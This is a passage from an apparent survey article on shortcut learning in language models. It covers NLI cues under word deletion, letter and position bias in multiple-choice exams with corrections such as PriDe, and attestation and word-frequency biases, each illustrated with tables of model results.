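Here s_clean is the score on intact items, s_pert is the score on damaged (perturbed) items, and c is the score expected from guessing. R is 100 if the damage makes no difference and 0 if it lowers the score to c. For example, Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on intact MNLI items, 55.6 points above the 33.3% expected from guessing. With the nouns removed, its R was 63, so it kept 63% of those 55.6 points, or about 35, and scored about 68%. On ANLI, it scored 75.2% on intact items and its R was 29, so it scored roughly 45% on the damaged ones.

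| Model | MNLI, intact | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, intact | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
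| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

The models that answer directly all kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI and only 14–29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. The two OLMo 3 models were trained on the same data, and although the larger one scored ten points higher on intact ANLI items, their R values were within five points of each other on both datasets.

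Grok 4.7, which writes out reasoning before it answers, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This could mean that reasoning changes how a model uses cues. But this is only one model, tested on only 400 items per task, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution.

Damaged text also pushes models towards a single answer. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items. For most of the models, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score across all items before picking the highest. The correction raised DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22 to 49. Mistral doesn't provide the scores needed for the correction, so its R of 36, the lowest on MNLI, may be too low.

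### Memorization or cues

MNLI has been online for years, so it may have been in the models' training data. A model that had memorized an item might recognize it even without the nouns.

The training text of the OLMo models is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of it for the test items. They found the premises of 21% of MNLI items, compared with 72% and 71% in the first two rounds of ANLI, which used passages from Wikipedia. Longer hypotheses from both datasets were rare in the training text. If familiarity with the text helped models cope with damage, ANLI should have held up better than MNLI, but it didn't. Within each dataset, items whose premises were found in the training text also held up no better than the others. Of 80 such comparisons, 7 showed a reliable difference, in both directions, and chance alone would produce about 4. The search could find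 only exact copies, so the models may still have seen reworded versions.

The better evidence comes from 368 new items. Their premises come from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, so none of the models could have seen it. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses. They followed MNLI's instructions and examples for 168 items, and for another 148 they followed instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 items pair earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia sentence. Fourteen volunteers labeled the items, and the researchers kept only those where the volunteers' labels matched the intended one.

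A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free ones, so the two styles did differ in their cues. The models' resilience on MNLI should disappear on both kinds of new item if it came from memorization, but survive on the MNLI-style items and shrink on the others if it came from cues.

Without nouns, the eight models kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items, about as much as on MNLI itself, and 37–57% on the cue-free items. Every model kept more on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. So these models can use MNLI's cues without having seen the items or been trained specifically for the task, possibly because people also tend to use negation in other writing when they contradict something.

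The researchers then deleted everything except nouns and verbs. This turns the bamboo seller's sentence into "woman is taking money sticks", which restores the subject matter and removes the "not". The advantage reversed, and the seven models tested this way kept 42–59% on the MNLI-style items and 62–74% on the cue-free ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis explain that MNLI's strongest cues are function words, the small grammatical words that this deletion removes. A negation word appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones.

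The reversal is weaker evidence for a shortcut than it looks, because deleting "not" removes a cue but also changes the sentence's meaning. Someone who fully understood "woman is taking money sticks" would no longer call it a contradiction either. The reversal shows that the models' answers depended on function words, but this would be true whether they used a shortcut or read the sentences correctly. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cue words. Most items had only one volunteer's label, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker.

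The pattern is less consistent on MNLI itself. When nouns were removed, Qwen and the two OLMo models lost less accuracy on items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right than on other items, but GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the items the classifier gets right. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis don't explain this, and say they can't rule out that the commercial models, whose training data is secret, memorized MNLI.

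### Damaged sentences and whole ones

A person asked to label "A is not taking for any of her" could sensibly guess contradiction, because nothing better is left to go on. That wouldn't mean the person ignores the nouns when they are there. Success on damaged input therefore shows that a model can use a cue, but not that it does so when given the whole pair.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with intact sentences. They took SNLI items that simple models got right, mostly by exploiting such cues, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise set in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, usually followed the new premise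 rather than the cue, even though it had trained on ordinary SNLI, cues included. It gave the new label 76–90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, and 42% of the time for the sixth, neutral to entailment.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, got a less favorable result when they instead replaced the premise with one picked at random from another item, which makes the correct label neutral in nearly every case. Models trained on MNLI kept their original answer of entailment or contradiction in 18–53% of cases, depending on the model. Models trained on RTE, a smaller dataset with weaker cues, almost never did.

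The two studies used different datasets, but their results may also be compatible. A model may weigh a relevant premise against the cue but fall back on the cue when the premise is irrelevant. That would be a form of coexistence. This fallback is also easy to remove. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences labeled neutral to the training data, one model went from changing its answer 71.5% of the time to 99.7%, with no loss of accuracy on MNLI. They point out that a model could pass their test by checking for shared words, since random pairs rarely have many, but that such a model would fail on HANS.

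The eight current models tested all scored 93–98% on the new cue-free items when given the complete items, compared with 98–100% on the MNLI-style items. This is the most direct evidence on whether current models depend on the cues, because models that did should have scored far lower without them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take this to mean that the models can draw the inference when no cue is available. However, the items were easy, and the instructions excluded only cues inside the hypothesis, so word overlap between premise and hypothesis may still have helped.

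They conclude that a high score on MNLI doesn't show whether a model understands, and that deleting words tests the benchmark as much as the model. They illustrate this by comparing MNLI with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages. A classifier that saw only the yes-or-no questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording of the questions reveals little about the answers. Yet with the passages removed, five language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had already learned the answers.

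## Answer order, option letters and questions answered from the options alone

Multiple-choice exams are a standard way to compare language models, but a model's choice may have little to do with the question. The model may tend to choose the option in a certain position, such as the last, or with a certain letter, such as "A". It may also pick out the right option from the wording of the options alone, much as a hypothesis-only classifier predicts NLI labels without the premise.

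Researchers usually give the model the question and the lettered options, followed by "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the researchers take the option letter with the highest probability as its answer. If a company doesn't reveal these probabilities, researchers use the letter the model writes. When a model reasons first, a program searches its text for the final choice. Because the answer usually has to be a letter, a preference for one letter can change it even if the model otherwise rates the right option highest.

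### Preference for a letter or a place

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models on exams that included MMLU, a set of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Moving every correct answer to A raised the score of LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5's score ranged from 60.9% when every correct answer was at D to 74.2% when every one was at C.

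Option A normally comes first, so a model that favors it could be responding to the letter or the position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labeled C, and in another test removed them and had the model give the option itself. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the possible positions of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that the letters were the main cause. But several models, including LLaMA-30B, were still clearly biased without letters. Removing the letters also changes how the answer is read from the model, which may account for some of the difference.

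A newer result suggests that an option's position, rather than its label, influences the model's choice. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose among options without seeing the question. It picked the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. However, all three kinds of label have a fixed order, so the model could be avoiding whichever label comes first in that order.

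The causes are uncertain. Song and colleagues list three that researchers have proposed: patterns in the training text, biased human raters, and causal masking, which lets each token use information only from the tokens before it. Letter frequencies in the training text can't be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues found different preferences in LLaMA models of different sizes trained on the same data.

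Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured the largest effect that option order could have on a model's score. They used the right answers to look for the best and worst order for each question. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% normally, 84.2% with the worst orders and 97.3% with the best. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, ranged from 24.6% to 98.7%. A random order would have a much smaller effect.

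They suggested that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options. When asked, the models said that more than one option was highly probable for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions, but this means little without the rate for other questions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) provides better evidence from 41 open models. In about 85% of pairs made up of one question whose answer changes with the order and one whose answer doesn't, the first has the smaller gap between its top two probabilities.

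### Recovering the preference behind the bias

Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. They rotated the four options, heat, light, solar and electrical, so that each appeared once at every letter. The model answered A all four times, so it was right only when heat was at A. In the other three orders, heat still got 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, compared with 56%, 56% and 68% for the option at A. Because a different wrong option was at A each time, heat had the highest average probability over the four orders.

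An invented case with simpler numbers shows the full calculation. Suppose a model's preference based on content alone is 45% heat, 30% light, 10% solar and 15% electrical. The model doubles the weight of whichever option is at A, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Four options have 24 possible orders, but the result depends only on which option is at A, so each of the first four rows below covers six orders.

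| Option at A | Heat | Light | Solar | Electrical | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 62% | 21% | 7% | 10% | Heat |
| Light | 35% | 46% | 8% | 12% | Light |
| Solar | 41% | 27% | 18% | 14% | Heat |
| Electrical | 39% | 26% | 9% | 26% | Heat |
| Average of all orders | 44% | 30% | 10% | 15% | Heat |

The model answers "light" in six orders, but the average comes within about a point of its content-based preference.

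Averaging over four rotations takes four runs per question. Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction called PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation). It assumes that a letter's probability is the product of a preference for the letter and a preference for the option beside it:

P_observed(letter) = P_prior(letter) · P_content(option at that letter) / Z

Z rescales the results to add up to 1. PriDe then works as follows:

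1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and run each one in all four rotations.
2. For each letter, average the logarithms of its four probabilities. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Every letter has held the same four options, so the content terms add up to the same total for each letter, and any difference between the averages comes from the letter preference.
3. Turn these averages back into probabilities that add up to 1. This is the prior for that question. Average the priors over the sample.
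4. Run each remaining question in one order only, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the letter with the highest result.

In the invented case, the prior is 40% for A and 20% for each of the other letters. When light is option A, it gets 46.2% and heat gets 34.6%. Dividing each by its letter's prior gives about 1.15 for light and 1.73 for heat, so the corrected answer is heat. PriDe doesn't require the right answers.

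### What the corrections leave behind

If a letter preference only masks a ranking based on content, removing the preference should leave an answer that stays the same in every option order. A stable answer would favor coexistence, at least between the letter preference and some use of content. Ok and colleagues' results suggest that for many questions, the answer would still change with the order.

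They measured the flip rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changes across rotations, and the skew, which is how unevenly those changing answers fall on the letters. A question with a stable answer contributes one answer to every letter, so only the changing answers can make the totals uneven. This gives an exact identity:

std(f) = flip rate · std(g)

Here f is each letter's share of all answers, g is its share of the answers to questions whose answers change, and std(g) is the skew. A bias score based on f can therefore fall even if as many answers change as before.

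On exams with at least three options, PriDe reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters for the right answer from 16.7 points to 9.6. But only 3.5% of questions stopped flipping, and 2.7% started. Dividing by the same prior with its letters scrambled made the skew worse, so PriDe had measured a real preference. PriDe uses one average prior for all questions, so the remaining flips could come from letter preferences that vary between questions.

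Another method runs each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. This stopped 15.9% of questions from flipping and caused 0.9% to start, but about two in five of those that stopped settled on a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, compared with 0.5 for PriDe.

The radiator question fits coexistence well, but these small gains suggest that such cases account for only a minority of errors. When an answer still varies after correction, the model has no clear ranking of the options by content that could compete with the bias. It may lack the relevant concept, or it may have narrowed the options to two and be unable to choose between them. Even a stable, correct ranking shows only that the model used the content, which it could have done by associating "radiator" with "heat".

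### Order effects in current models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving every correct answer in MMLU. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst letter.

| Model | Answering directly | After "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
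| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but Qwen3-235B did worse than Qwen3-8B when answering directly. Reasoning first reduced the gap for most models, and DeepSeek-V3.2's built-in thinking mode reduced it further. Reasoning first probably helps because a model that has already written out its answer only needs to find the matching letter. It didn't help GPT-3.5 much in 2023, when the model's standard deviation fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 points. Reasoning also works less reliably outside English. With the same step-by-step prompt, the gap was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 27.5 points for Qwen3-30B in Japanese.

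Some apparent order effects in the newest models are random variation between runs. Ok and colleagues gave three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions with the answer options in four rotated orders, and repeated one of the orders. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.6% of its answers when the order changed and 1.7% when it didn't. Only GPT-6 Luna showed a detectable order effect, changing 21.0% of its answers when the order changed and 16.8% when it didn't.

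The order of the options can also affect whether a model gives a definite answer. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social bias that include an "unknown" option. On 7.8% of them, the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when only the order of the options changed.

Solved examples in the prompt add another cue. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, gave 13 open models questions and options made of random words. When the right answers to the examples and the test questions all had the same letter, some models scored over 95%. As with the damaged NLI sentences, this doesn't show that models follow the pattern when a question makes sense. Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with dashes and had the models write out their chosen option. Median scores on the nonsense questions fell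 by 12.5 to 52 points, and on real exams the variance across answer orders fell to about a third, with little loss of accuracy.

### Choosing without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the options without the question on three multiple-choice tests. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. LLaMA-2 70B did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short text. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have shown which answers were right.

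To test whether the models had memorized the exams, the researchers showed them each question with four blank options or four copies of the right answer. A model that remembered the correct letter could have given it, but the models did little or no better than the baseline. This doesn't rule out that they remembered the answer's wording. The researchers also had the models judge each option separately. On MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they seem to have compared the options.

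A model can compare the options to work out what the hidden question was. When the researchers told models to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it, the models did about as well as when they chose an option directly. The researchers examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 chose correctly and had written a question that one of the options answered. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the hidden one. Reconstructing a question this way requires some grasp of how the options relate, so a model that answers without seeing the question may still be using the concept being tested.

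Reasoning models can also answer questions from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC this way. The researchers also read the reasoning of three other models. When these models tried to guess the missing ARC question, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they chose the right answer and 9% if they chose a wrong one. Other right answers relied on cruder cues. One question asked which option best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked "car engine" because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it picked the glass bottle. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer, although these samples passed three standard checks.

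Ovcharov tested models on an exam for Ukrainian judges, after removing the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of the remaining 8,128 questions right from the options alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but only because it chose A 92% of the time and A was right for 29% of the questions. To correct for such letter preferences, Ovcharov multiplied how often a model chose each letter by how often that letter was right, then subtracted the sum of these products from the model's score. This left 26.5 points for GPT-5.6, 24.0 for Gemini, 8.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.5 for Llama.

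Ovcharov also moved the right answer to each of the four positions in turn on 400 questions. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the right answer at a given position equals how often it picks that position, so its four accuracies must add up to 100%. GPT-5.6's added up to 201%. Sonnet's ranged from 12.2% at A to 65.0% at D and added up to 143%, so a strong position bias coexisted in one model with some use of the options' content, which may reflect legal knowledge or something shallower.

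One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the law can reject the second without seeing the question, but a model could also pick the first because it is a familiar legal phrase. Searching Ukrainian legislation for each option's opening words got only 12.8% of the full exam right, so exact quotation isn't enough to explain the scores, though looser familiarity with the wording could still contribute.

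Models do no better than guessing from the options alone when the options mean nothing without the question. In the multiple-choice part of LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the options are phrases like "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. Without the question, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

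## Remembered facts and word frequency in place of the given text

In an inference task, a model should judge only what follows from the premise. But pretraining teaches it many facts and how common different words are, and it can use either to guess the label. Because these shortcuts come from pretraining rather than the habits of crowd workers, they can affect a model that has never trained on an inference dataset.

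### Believing the hypothesis

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call the first shortcut attestation bias. A model with this bias tends to answer "entailment" when its training text attests to the hypothesis, even if the premise doesn't support it. For example, "Google owns YouTube" doesn't follow from "Google advertises on YouTube", but a biased model may answer "entailment" because Google does own YouTube. People make similar mistakes, which psychologists call belief bias. The shortcut often gives the right answer because premises about real people and places are often true, and whatever follows from a true premise is also true.

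The study used the Levy/Holt dataset, in which the premise and hypothesis mention the same two things and differ only in how they relate them. "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but the reverse doesn't hold. McKenna and colleagues kept only such one-way pairs, which they call directional entailments. The dataset includes each pair in both directions, so a model whose answers depend only on how similar the two sentences are will be right half the time.

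The researchers tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B. They showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They then gave each hypothesis a random new premise about the same two things. For the hypothesis that George Bush is a politician from Texas, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail it. GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it had judged true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. A manual check found that 9.6% of the new premises did entail the hypothesis by accident, so even a perfect model would sometimes have answered "entailment".

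Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped. The two rates fell to 39.0% and 17.6%, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so instruction tuning can't be the source of the bias. The bias requires only that a model has learned the fact, not that it has memorized test items, as some models may have done with MNLI.

GPT-3.5's answers depended on both the premise and whether it classed the hypothesis as true. With the original premises, half of which entail the hypothesis, it answered "entailment" for 77.6% of the hypotheses it classed as true and 63.6% of the others. Both figures fell steeply when random premises replaced the original ones.

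### Names as keys to memory

If a model relies on remembered facts, changing the names in a sentence should lower its accuracy, even when the logic stays the same. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and the inference is equally valid with Helsinki and Granny Smith apples in their place. The table shows the percentage of entailments that each model recognized.

| Names in the sentences | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
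|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders ("location X", "food Y") | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Random rare names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Random common names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

All three models did worse with common names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that names help models look up stored facts, and that the more often something appears in a model's training data, the worse the model is at drawing new inferences about it. Part of the reason may be that a model rejects a hypothesis, such as that Helsinki exports apples, because its training data includes enough about Helsinki to make the claim seem false. This would be the reverse of the bias toward accepting hypotheses that seem true. The pattern was weaker on RTE-1, a dataset with more varied sentences, where LLaMA did better with rare names than with the original ones.

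The bias has a large effect on scores. On a scale where guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on items where its belief gives the right answer and 10.8 on items where its belief gives the wrong one. On the second kind, PaLM scored 31.5 and LLaMA scored 8.1. GPT-4 also did worse on the second kind than on the first, in a smaller test that used the other models' beliefs as a proxy for its own.

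Replacing the names with placeholders reduced GPT-3.5's gap from 74 points to 48. Remembered facts can't explain most of the remaining gap, because without names GPT-3.5 judged only two of the hypotheses to be true. The two groups of items must also differ in some other way, and one likely difference is how general the hypotheses are. "Geysers are found in New Zealand" is a weaker claim than "Geysers are common to New Zealand", so it is easier to believe and more likely to follow from another statement.

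Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, present a method that uses this bias. A model rewrites the premise as several statements that its training text is likely to support. The method then judges the inference for each statement and combines the answers.

### Rare words and general words

Under relative frequency bias, a model answers "entailment" when the premise's wording is rarer than the hypothesis's. "Sprint" is rarer than "run", so a model using this rule correctly accepts "Ann ran home" after "Ann sprinted home" and rejects the reverse. The rule works because "run" covers sprints and many other runs, so writers have more occasions to use it.

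Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared word frequencies in verb pairs from WordNet, a database that links specific words to more general ones, such as "whisper" to "talk". On average, the general verbs were about three times as frequent as the specific ones. But some general words are rare because they are technical. "The boy ate the coin" entails "The boy ingested the coin", but "ingested" is much rarer than "ate", so a rule that predicts entailment when the second sentence uses the more frequent word would get this pair wrong.

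To measure the bias, McKenna and colleagues estimated how common each wording was, leaving out the names, from Google's counts of phrases in books. They used random premises again, so nearly every "entailment" answer was a mistake. They also replaced the names with placeholders so that models couldn't recall facts about them. LLaMA was 1.6 times as likely to make the mistake when the premise was rarer than the hypothesis as when it was more common. The ratio was 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. The effect was weaker with the real names left in, which suggests that models rely more on frequency when they have no fact to recall.

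The results with random premises favor the view that the models use word frequency as a substitute for understanding which words are more general. Another possibility is that they do understand this, and their answers follow frequency only because general words are common. But someone who understands that running is more general than sprinting doesn't think that any rare action entails a common one. Most of the random premises weren't related to their hypotheses as sprinting is to running, and frequency still affected the models' answers.

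But the models could also have been responding to vagueness. A vague hypothesis is more likely to be true whatever the premise is, and vague words tend to be common. This experiment didn't separate the two effects, which would require varying word frequency while keeping vagueness fixed.

The models can't be using frequency alone. On Levy/Holt with the original names, they scored only about ten points lower on examples where frequency gives the wrong answer than on examples where it gives the right one. PaLM still scored 53.0 on the examples where frequency gives the wrong answer, on the scale where guessing gets 0.

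### Fine-tuning that trades one shortcut for another

Training a model on valid inferences whose conclusions are false in the real world can discourage attestation bias, because the model's beliefs about the world no longer help it answer. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) built such training data in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*. Training on it reduced the bias and improved inference, but Cheng, Wang and Steedman found that the same kind of data increased reliance on word frequency. The table shows how well four models separated entailments from non-entailments in Levy/Holt before and after this training (higher is better).

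| Model | Frequency gives the right answer | Frequency gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 → 85.2 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 → 80.8 | 65.0 → 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 → 83.6 | 57.2 → 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 → 85.3 | 70.6 → 69.7 |

The smaller models improved by 7 to 18 points where word frequency helped and hardly changed where it misled. This is because, in the data, the hypothesis's verbs were on average almost six times as frequent as the premise's when the hypothesis followed from the premise, and less than a third as frequent when it didn't. The researchers had made belief useless as a cue but left word frequency as a strong one.

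The frequency cue is much weaker in MNLI, where the verbs in entailed hypotheses are only about 5% more frequent than those in their premises. Training on MNLI widened LLaMA-3-8B's gap by about one point, compared with ten for the other data.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman say that fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to reason from common wording to rare wording. The table shows little sign of that, since the scores in the last column moved by less than three points. The models seem to have kept whatever ability they had on these items and gained a better shortcut for the rest. Items that go against frequency may also be harder for other reasons, and the study has no human scores for comparison.

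### Knowing the numbers but not comparing them

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, distinguished facts a model lacks from facts it has but doesn't use. They asked models questions like "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?", also asked for each river's length, and checked whether a model's choice agreed with the lengths it gave. They tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten quantities, including the heights of buildings and the populations of cities.

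The models would have compared pairs more accurately by using their own numerical estimates. The smallest models did barely better than chance when comparing pairs directly, but ranking the pairs by their estimates was more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave better estimates than some much larger models but made worse direct comparisons. The method slightly favors the numerical estimates, because the researchers used the most confident of three for each number.

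Three cues influenced the choices:

- **Order.** Models favored the first or the second name in the question.
- **Popularity.** They favored the entity whose Wikipedia page gets more views.
- **Co-occurrence.** They favored a name that tends to appear in the same contexts as words like "longest".

These cues are often right, since people write more about Mount Everest because it is the tallest mountain. To separate them, Lehmann and colleagues picked a balanced set of questions in which each cue was right half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were right. They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

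RR = P(correct | the cue favors the right answer) / P(correct | the cue favors the wrong answer)

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. Order had a larger effect than popularity or co-occurrence in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. Popularity had ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25, and co-occurrence about 1.05 to 1.15. The ratio for the model's own numbers grew with model size, to around 1.5 in the largest models.

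A simple statistical formula using only the three cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did. Larger models also used the cues, but more selectively. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow their numbers when the two numbers were far apart and to rely on the cues when their numbers were unreliable. In the smallest models, the size of the gap made almost no difference. Some of this behavior is reasonable, since popularity is weak but usable evidence for someone who has only a vague idea of both lengths.

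These results fit coexistence better than replacement, although the study examined only the models' answers, not their internal workings. A model that answers directly must also retrieve two numbers and compare them before it writes its first word, which is harder than stating one number. When Lehmann and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason first, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points. Agreement between the models' answers and their own numbers rose by about as much but remained incomplete. In many of the written explanations the researchers read, the model seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to justify its choice.

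### Answers that sound probable

In all these cases, something the model learned earlier competes with the question in front of it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, trace many errors to a general form of this competition. (The first author also led the HANS study.) Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it, and the researchers argue that this training leaves models biased towards probable text even when probability is irrelevant to the task. They start from Bayes' rule:

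P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how probable the output is as text. In a task with only one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, and the second shouldn't matter. But a model's estimate of fit is never perfect, so the first factor stays above zero for some wrong answers. If the right answer fits the input ten times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is fifty times as probable a piece of text, the model will favor the wrong answer by five to one.

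The researchers tested this on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding means moving every letter back by that number, and the procedure is the same for every message. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It also reversed word lists with 97% accuracy when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

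In one case, the encoded message said that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". It decoded every other letter correctly, and its error made the sentence more ordinary. A working decoding procedure and a strong expectation about a single word seem to have coexisted here, and the expectation overrode the procedure.

Other results suggest that GPT-4 had no general procedure. It decoded at least half of the messages correctly for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones in a large sample of web text, but less than 3% for every other shift. Moving letters by 12 places is no more complicated than moving them by 13, so a model that had the concept of shifting should be able to do both. Claude 3 also did best at 13 but could decode some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method. All the models were also much better at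 forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters.

McCoy and colleagues claim that improbable answers and rare tasks are harder for models, not impossible. GPT-4 was much more accurate on the ciphers when it worked step by step, but probability still affected its accuracy. People also find familiar tasks easier. The researchers expect this effect to be smaller in people than in models, but they didn't test people.

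McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. Even the lower figure was close to GPT-4's score on probable sentences.

The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but partly because the tasks had become too easy. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting alphabetically than in reverse. It formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy but used far more reasoning than for first letters, so the rare version was still harder for it in a way that accuracy didn't show.

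### Known facts that newer models don't use

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for the same failures in newer models. They described a scientist in terms that fitted two real people, added a fact that ruled one of them out, and asked the models which of the two it was. They also asked the models about that fact separately for each person. The table shows the results for 2,925 questions, with less reasoning and with more.

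| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers when the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% → 10.6% | 34.5% → 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% → 6.2% | 19.0% → 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% → 10.3% | 7.9% → 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% → 3.2% | 2.0% → 2.6% |

Missing knowledge therefore explains only some of the errors. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, errors fell to zero in six of the eight settings and were at most 3.4% in the others. The models could compare the scientists when they didn't also have to recall the facts. Gemini's low error rates may partly reflect its role in writing the questions.

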